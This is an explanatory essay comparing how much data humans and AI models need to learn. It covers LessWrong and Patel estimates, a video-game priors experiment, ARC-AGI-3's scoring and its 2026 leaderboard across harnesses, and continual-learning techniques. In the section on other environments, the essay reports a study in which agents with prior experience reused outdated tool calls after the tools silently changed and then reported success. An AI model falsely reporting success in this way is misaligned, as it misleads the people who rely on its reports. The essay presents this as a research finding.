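The word count leaves out everything children see, hear and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The LessWrong post repeats the calculation with more careful numbers. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries roughly 10 bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the post counts it as adding only a fifth. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12, this comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 ×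 10^14 bits, so the child has received 15 times as much.

Patel's estimate is much lower. He thinks all the senses together would bring a young adult's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still hundreds of times less than a frontier model gets. Spread over 18 years, 100 billion tokens is about 260 per waking second. The LessWrong figures imply about 3 million per second for vision alone, if a token of text carries four bits. The dispute is therefore about how much of what reaches the eye is worth counting. Most of it is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and the post says its figures aren't corrected for repetition over longer periods.

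Patel and Byrnes have a better reply, which avoids the counting. People who are born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at things that depend on the missing senses. Byrnes says from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he calls the figure controversial. If he is right, people can lose nearly all of their sensory data and still learn quickly. But according to a guess in the LessWrong post, including the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child would still take in more information than the text collection contains.

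Even so, children can become good learners without a huge stream of pictures, as blind children do. Patel's remark about deafness is weaker. He says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure for how many they do take in, and a deaf child in a signing family may see sign language all day.

### What a lifetime of experience is worth

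The LessWrong post puts most weight on prior experience. It argues that comparing a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours with a network that starts from random weights is unfair, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control their own body. On this view, the driving lessons only adjust what the teenager already knows.

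An experiment with a video game shows how much such knowledge can matter. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. They disguised different parts of the game without changing its layout, rules or shortest solution. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, who could play only once. The players were told to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

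| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similar things no longer look similar | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
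| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, the players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 because so many players gave up. If those who gave up found the game hardest, the average of 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

Broad assumptions mattered more than specific facts. Players took longer when they couldn't tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but couldn't identify them. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time only to about 3 minutes.

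To check whether the disguises simply made the game harder for any learner to see, the researchers gave similar versions of a smaller game to an RL agent that earned extra reward for exploring. They used a smaller game because no agent they had could solve the full one. Three of the four disguises made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attributed this to the design of its network, which applies the same feature detectors everywhere on the screen and so has a built-in assumption about similarity. This also shows that a design that takes only a few lines to specify can speed up learning, which makes the small size of the genome less of an obstacle.

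The experiment supports the LessWrong post's claim that much of human speed comes from what people already know, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge explains the whole gap. Hiding the visual cues slowed people down by a factor of 11. In a version of the smaller game with unfamiliar pictures, people needed about 6,500 actions, up from 3,000 with the normal ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. So even with unfamiliar pictures, people learned about 600 times faster than the agent. They still knew, among much else, that things fall and that games have goals, and no experiment can remove all of that knowledge from an adult.

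Byrnes accepts that the usual driving comparison is unfair, but he thinks a fair one would lead to the same conclusion. He argues that no existing general learning program could drive after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it could use, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. If one could, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

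The post's author replied that size was a major obstacle. The computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 32 billion weights, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But two years is much more than 30 hours. The author also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing. The car's limited memory can't explain why nobody has shown such fast learning in a data centre, where models can be much larger. Byrnes's argument is stronger on this point, though both agree that an adult's speed depends heavily on what came before.

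Some people go further and say that in-context learning is the fair comparison, because a trained model facing a new task is in the same position as an educated adult. The LessWrong post gives the example of a model that reads the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then uses it correctly. By this standard, the model needs about as much material as a programmer would. This way of counting is reasonable and treats pre-training as a prior, as Chollet's formula allows. But it covers only what a model can learn from its context, and developers still train models separately in many skills.

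### The data for one more skill

Total data is everything a learner has taken in since it began, while marginal data is what a learner that already knows a lot needs to learn one more skill. The case against present methods depends mainly on marginal data, because the dispute is about whether a system can learn quickly in a new domain. If a model needed pre-training only once and could then learn each new skill from a few examples, the trillions of tokens used in pre-training would matter much less.

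Patel thinks models also need far more data than people to learn each additional skill. He says a trained model needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. As evidence, he cites the expert work that AI developers buy from outside suppliers. These suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts. Together, the suppliers earn billions of dollars a year. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

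This shows how much data developers find worth buying, which may be far more than the minimum a model needs to learn a skill. A company that sells a skill to millions of users will keep paying for rare cases and small improvements long after the model is roughly competent. Patel doesn't measure how a model and a human novice perform after the same small amount of practice, so his evidence gives no marginal ratio to compare with the 50,000.

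One result suggests that standard practice wastes much of the data added after pre-training. Kim and colleagues also trained pre-trained models further on mathematical web pages. With repeated passes and averaged predictions, 4 billion tokens improved the models more than the standard method did with all 73 billion. They put the reduction in data at 17.5 times, much larger than the reduction they found for total data. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times all that Patel's young adult has heard or read, and it improved the models in only one subject.

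### Whether progress came from data or from better models

If developers were closing the gap, newer models should learn more from the same text. Patel wrote in June that he saw little sign of this, and in September he and Han published a test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (a network design and its training settings) and a public collection of text. They trained small models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

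At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, while switching to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. If model size and data shrink in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla results recommend, cutting computing power by a factor of 3.7 cuts the text needed by a factor of about 1.9. Six years of published improvements to recipes therefore roughly halved the data these small models needed.

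Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and from data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in the scores. Measured in computing power, however, the gains overlap. The 2025 recipe and text together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would give 44 times.

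The experiment's main limit is its scale, as the researchers acknowledge. Their largest compute budget was about 58,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's in 2022. Many changes to training recipes are meant to keep very large runs from failing, and a small run can't show their value. Careful text filtering probably also matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The researchers could tune only a few training settings, and programming benchmarks might have given different results. They mostly compared selections from the same web crawl, so the results don't apply to text written by experts or generated by models. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which they credit with much of the progress of the last two years.

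Within those limits, the result supports Patel's view that pre-training improved mainly because developers found better text. Models could still keep improving quickly without learning any more efficiently. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that people improve a text collection largely by trying filters and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do too.

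## Learning from context, and what ARC-AGI-3 showed

Pre-training takes far more data than any person sees, but developers do it only once per model. If it teaches the model a good general way of learning, the finished model could pick up new tasks from very little experience, with no change to its weights. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well models do this. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% by November, although part of the rise came from the software around the models.

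### How a model with fixed weights can learn

Learning without changing the weights sounds contradictory, so a toy case may help. Imagine training a small network to predict coin flips. Every training sequence comes from a different coin, and each coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Memorising coins is useless, because the network never meets the same one twice. But it can learn a rule for judging any coin by its flips so far. After k heads in n flips, the best possible prediction is:

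chance of heads on the next flip = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Training rewards better predictions, so it pushes the weights towards computing something close to this formula. Then we freeze the weights and give the network a new coin. Its predicted chance of heads starts at 50%, moves to 75% after 8 heads in 10 flips, and reaches 79% after 80 heads in 100. All its information about this coin comes from the flips in the context, which it processes using a method for learning about coins stored in the weights.

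Ordinary text trains language models in a similar way, because much of it is predictable only from what came earlier in the same document. For example, a novel may repeat a character's invented name, or a report may keep using an unusual table format. A model that uses these clues predicts better, so training strengthens whatever procedures pick them up. The transformer design suits this well because its attention mechanism compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and takes information from those that look relevant.

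RL adds practice at finding things out. A model fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program might read some files, guess at the cause, run a test, see that the guess was wrong and try another. If the program ends up working, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including the investigation. After enough varied tasks, the weights contain habits, such as testing a guess before relying on it, that can be useful in settings the model has never seen. RL also trains models to reason at length before they answer. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), credits this reasoning with the first real progress on ARC-AGI-1, and notes that models without it still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026.

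When a task is too long for the model's context window, the harness's notes extend the model's memory, but they contain only what was written down, usually by the model.

The coin network also shows how this kind of learning can fail. If a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, the network will keep predicting about 50%, no matter how many flips it is given, because no coin in its training behaved like that. A person would probably spot the pattern within a dozen flips. If some of the training coins had alternated, training would have rewarded checking for the pattern.

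People who think scaling is enough can appeal to this last point. If narrow training produces a narrow way of learning, more varied training should produce a more general one, and longer contexts and better notes would let that learning continue for longer. Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. But no set of training tasks may be varied enough, since new kinds of work keep appearing that no model was trained on. Testing this requires giving models tasks that are new to them and measuring how much experience they need to learn them.

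### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them and keeps 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The standard prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. Human testers got equivalent information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

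Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. Players who win a level for the wrong reason therefore tend to fail later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of one game on the mistaken theory that it was pushing boxes, then failed the second level because it relied on the same theory.

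ARC-AGI-3 relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. This includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The benchmark uses no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go".

ARC Prize also had a practical test of novelty that, like Chollet's formula, used program length. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. ARC Prize used automated players that pressed random keys to check that winning by luck was unlikely, except sometimes in the tutorials.

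ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person would not finish them all.

### How the scoring works

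The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for a single level:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level the first time they played the game. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

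For example, suppose five people finish a level, in 25, 32, 40, 58 and 90 actions. The baseline is 40, and an agent would score as follows:

| Agent's actions | Baseline ÷ actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 80 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 1 | 100% |
| 30 | 1.33 | 115% (178% before the cap) |

In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median, which is 200 actions here. An unfinished level scores zero. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, like the documentation.)

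Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. An agent that completes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average of all the game scores, each capped at 100%.

Squaring exaggerates a player's inefficiency. An agent that finished every level of every game, but used twice as many actions as the baseline, would score only 25%. The baseline also excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above an average person's.

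### From half a per cent to 100%

At launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The technical report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. These models used ARC Prize's official harness, now called the standard harness, which gave them no tools. The Decoder reported slightly different launch scores, with Gemini highest at 0.37%. ARC Prize later made the scoring more lenient by changing the human baseline from the second-best person to the median and raising the cap from 1.0 to 1.15.

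GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness in early July. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved long-open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, the highest score as of 24 July.

OpenAI examined the records of Sol's games and blamed two features of the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again at each turn. Second, the harness began deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reports that the text consists mostly of frames, which are grids of 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters would hold no more than 42 frames, fewer than many levels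 need.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

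By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them as follows:

- The standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep during a game.
- The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

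| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions. It also raised the score a lot with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that loses its earlier thinking has to redo it at every turn, while one that keeps it can often continue with its plan.

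The finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels presumably comes from the adapter runs, because an agent that did so on 96% of all levels couldn't score as low as 62.7%. ARC Prize also examined how Astra played and found that it turned each game into a compact world model, an internal model of how the environment responds to actions. Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

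Other companies caught up within weeks. By 4 December, when ARC Prize announced its results for the year, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November, confirms the two adapter scores. It also gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, but doesn't name the harness for any entry. The standard-harness scores for these newer models come from Faisal's article alone. The year's main results are:

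| Date of entry (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

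The leading models scored far higher than most others. In the same table, xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6%, although it solves 82% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Some models evidently find it much easier to work out a rule from given examples than to discover one by acting.

### How much of the learning is in the harness

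TNW correctly pointed out that the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, is between a score with the adapter and one without it. But the claim in its headline goes too far, because the newer model was much better under either setup. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. When Sol kept its reasoning and used compaction, it scored only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%.

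ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its own game history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that engineers can put their own intelligence into a harness, and that the benefit may not carry over to games they haven't seen. (Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, and co-authors later won the competition's best paper prize with a similar approach.) Later harnesses are more elaborate, and one called *Schema* (2026) let two frontier models finish all 25 public games.

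Unlike the other harness, the provider adapter contains no strategy for these games. It lets the model keep its own reasoning, as human players do, so it is the fairer of the two for judging how quickly a system learns.

The standard harness also measures how well a model can write down what it has learned. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when it has to rely on its notes, and Gemini 4 Argon loses 48. Dwarkesh Patel had the same trouble with session summaries in 2025. This weakness may never show up in a game that lasts a few minutes if the harness keeps the model's reasoning, but it will in a job that lasts months, because no context can hold everything.

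Agents can still learn a lot through notes. In December 2026, Frieder's agents learned unfamiliar games using only their context and files. The underlying model had learned a general way of investigating during training, while everything the agents learned about a specific game was in text.

ARC Prize's harnesses also keep notes only within a single game, so a model starts each game afresh and the benchmark doesn't measure whether it improves from one game to the next. The human testers played about nine games in a sitting and could get used to the style of the puzzles, which makes the models' efficiency a little more impressive.

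### Whether this counts as fast learning in new domains

The second premise of the pessimists' argument is that present methods do not learn new domains as fast as people do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 appear to refute this. The private games were new to the models, and ARC Prize designed them to be unlike existing games and unlike each other. Astra had to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and it usually needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. It did this with ordinary pre-training, RL and in-context learning, which are the methods the premise is about.

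Astra had already trained on a vast amount of data, as a pessimist can point out, but the case against present methods depends mainly on how much data a model needs to learn one more skill. The models needed very little to learn these games.

The better reply is that the games are a special kind of domain. They are short, with a small grid and few actions. They follow exact rules, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. They also require no specialised knowledge, as *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes. In an office, by contrast, the boss's preferences follow no exact rules, feedback may come weeks late or never, and much of what a new employee needs to know is specific to the company.

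ARC Prize's account of reasoning models supports this narrow reading. According to the technical report, these models can automate a domain if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and something can check the answers exactly. ARC-AGI-3 meets both conditions, since any frontier model has learned that objects collide and the game confirms each win. The high scores are therefore consistent with that account.

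ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games are nevertheless relevant to ordinary work. It calls them the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. If that is right, failing the games would be strong evidence that a model can't adapt to a new job, but passing them would be weaker evidence that it can, because a real job also makes other demands.

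Another worry is that developers may prepare models specifically for the benchmark. ARC Prize believes that frontier models had seen a lot of material resembling its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. Developers could also generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent training on similar games. If developers did this, the scores would partly reflect experience that the action count leaves out.

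Results from other environments are mixed, and most are hard to interpret. *LiveCraft* (2026) tests agents in open worlds that keep moving while the agent thinks. In its basic real-time setting, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the 8 survival stages and 2 of the 20 small maps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores in single figures on ARC-AGI-3, solved 2 stages and 1 map. Astra therefore had no clear advantage here, despite its near-perfect record in ARC Prize's games. However, it often ended its sessions with most of the time unused, so its low score may reflect giving up early as much as an inability to learn. When the world waited for each move, Astra solved 4 stages and 3 maps.

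The results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The six included both models in the title, which had scored 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But an employee needs judgement, reliability and taste as well as the ability to learn, and we can't tell from finished work which of these the models lacked.

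An experiment in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on learning. The researchers let agents gain experience with a set of software tools, then changed the tools without announcing it. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded, but the experienced agents failed on most tasks. They copied the calls that had worked before, even when the tool's current definition showed the change, and then reported success. The failure appeared with every kind of memory the team tested, from conversation histories to saved notes. More experience made it worse, and telling the agents about the update barely helped.

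People also persist in old habits, and the experiment doesn't show how human workers would have done. Still, it exposes a weakness that a short game may not reveal. Office workers often have to deal with rules that change without notice after weeks of successful use. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to revise its theory when a new level begins, but it doesn't face that kind of change.

In late 2026, several companies' models, built with present methods, could learn some new domains from as little experience as people need. On balance, then, the premise is false as pessimists usually state it. It is still true that nobody has shown the same speed in domains that take people weeks or months to learn, where feedback is poor and the rules gradually change. This narrower premise weakens the case for a research path much less, because it concerns how far a working method extends. Researchers can test it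 by making the tasks longer and the feedback worse until the models fall behind people.

ARC Prize aims to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the focus will shift to what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation. Low scores would show that something is still missing from general AI, but they would not support the second premise, because most people learn a trade without inventing anything.

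## Models whose weights keep changing after release

A model can keep everything it needs to learn a small game in its context, but a skilled trade takes months to learn, and some researchers think a model will master one only if its weights keep changing after release. The main obstacle has been catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have found several ways to reduce it but have tested them mostly on small models, and the leading agents in 2026 benchmarks still had fixed weights.

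### Why context may not be enough

A model's context window can hold only a limited amount of text. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an office worker hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to two million words in 1,000 working hours, or about six months. That would roughly fill the largest context windows of early 2026. A harness can summarise old material or store it and retrieve it later, but then something has to decide what to keep and when to bring it back, as the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out in May 2026 in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*. He added that models often learn a task well within a context, but that there is no general method for carrying what they learned beyond it.

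Stored text also suits facts better than skills. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) call retrieval a natural way to supply a model with facts, but they doubt that it would work for coding or reasoning, where it is hard to know what to retrieve. A programmer who has fixed a thousand bugs doesn't fix the next one by looking up the most similar, and notes on those bugs would be a poor substitute for the practice of fixing them.

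### How a network forgets

Suppose a tiny network predicts how much a customer will like a dish, from −1 (hates it) to 1 (loves it). It has one weight for "spicy" and one for "noodles", and its prediction is the sum of the weights that apply to the dish. After a wrong prediction, training changes each of those weights by half the error.

Task A is to learn that the customer loves spicy noodles, and the later task B is to learn that the same customer hates spicy soup.

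| Stage | "Spicy" weight | "Noodles" weight | Prediction for spicy noodles (correct: 1) | Prediction for spicy soup (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After task A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Task B, first step | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Task B, second step | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| After task B | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The soup contains no noodles, so task B changes only the "spicy" weight, but the answer to task A depended on that weight too. After this training, the network predicts that the customer dislikes the noodles. Weights of −1 for "spicy" and 2 for "noodles" would get both dishes right. Training on the soup alone doesn't reach these weights, because it stops once the soup's error is gone and nothing penalises errors on task A.

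Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, measured the same conflict in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested its older knowledge with a separate question set, NaturalQuestions. The table shows the results of retraining all the weights with a simple training algorithm at different step sizes. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Step size | Score on the new facts | Score on older knowledge |
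|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Small training steps preserved the model's old knowledge but taught it almost nothing, while large steps taught it many of the new facts but erased nearly all the knowledge tested by the other questions. The model learned the facts better with a more elaborate training algorithm, but its score on older knowledge still fell by 89%.

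### Mixing in old data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. If the dish network trains alternately on the noodles and the soup after task B, its weights move towards −1 and 2. After ten rounds, it predicts 0.97 for the noodles and −0.97 for the soup.

Brains may do something similar. According to a theory that Lampinen describes, the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

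Replay works, as Lin and colleagues accept, but the more tasks a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse. Modern language models also go through several rounds of training with different aims, so developers have to preserve more than one kind of old behaviour. Earlier researchers worried mainly about the space needed to store old examples, but *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that for large models the computing power needed to train on those examples matters more. Privacy restrictions can also make replay impossible by preventing a company from keeping the old data.

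### Changing fewer weights

Another approach is to leave most of the model alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fixes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In simplified form:

W′ = W + B × A

- W is a table of the original weights, which stay fixed.
- A and B are much smaller tables, which training adjusts.
- W′ is the table the model uses afterwards.

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million weights. If B has 2,048 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 2,048 columns, together they hold 131,072 weights, about 3% as many as W. Transformer compares adding these weights to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and points out that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unmanageable number of notes. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with this method.

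Removing the weights that LoRA adds undoes any forgetting by restoring the original model, but LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting while those weights are in use. In the dish network, an added weight of −1.5 on "spicy" would fix the prediction for soup and spoil the one for noodles, even though the original 0.5 would still be stored. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, LoRA cut the score on older knowledge by 71%, not much less than full retraining did. They cite earlier work which found that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully retrained ones but also learn less.

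Their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, tries to find weights that matter to the new fact and to little else. They replaced part of one layer in the middle of the network with a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds a short list of weights, and the model uses only a small number of slots for each token. To choose which slots to train, they gave each one a score:

score = (uses of this slot ÷ uses of all slots) × log[(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)]

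The first part counts how often the new material uses the slot. N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 probably does something general, such as handling grammar. The logarithm is then log(1), or zero, so training doesn't change the slot. If only 9 of the batches use a slot, the logarithm is about 4.6, which makes the slot a good place to store something new.

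For each fact, the team trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on older knowledge fell by only 11%. Some facts needed far fewer slots. Changing 25 was enough to teach the model that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The choice of slots was essential, because the forgetting returned when the team trained every slot the model used.

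The method also worked in a second test, where the model learned from a stream of Wikipedia paragraphs. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), a follow-up, added memory layers to models that had already been pre-trained. Sparse training again caused little forgetting, while full retraining badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. But in both papers the models were learning facts, which a harness could have looked up for them. Lin and colleagues say they still need to try larger models and harder skills, such as coding. A skill may also be harder than a fact to confine to a few hundred slots.

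### Memory that changes while the model works

With replay, LoRA and sparse memory, somebody still has to decide when to train. Test-time training makes training part of using the model. The system constructs an exercise from the input and adjusts some weights before it answers. Given a puzzle with three worked examples, it could hide one and train itself to predict it from the other two. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark, points out that this counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later. A system that resets its weights after every puzzle can't carry what it learned over to the next one.

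There is little evidence yet about how test-time training affects performance over a long stretch of work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have usually measured how well it predicts text, absorbs given facts or handles a new task with a prepared training set. None of these measures shows whether a system gets better at its job over time.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, builds the changing weights into the model. It has a main network, which stays fixed during use, and a small memory network that keeps learning. The memory associates keys with values, much as a person might associate a colleague's name with a job title. At each step, the memory predicts the value that belongs to the current key, and the error determines how much its weights change. In a later version of the design, the update works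 roughly like this:

new memory = α × old memory − η × gradient of (predicted value − actual value)²

- α (alpha) controls how much of the old memory to keep.
- η (eta) sets the size of the step.
- The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error.

The gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a surprising value changes the memory much more than an expected one. This is a sensible way to ration limited space, but it can give more weight to a surprising misprint than to a customer's routine complaint, even when the complaint is more important. When α is below 1, old contents also fade unless something refreshes them.

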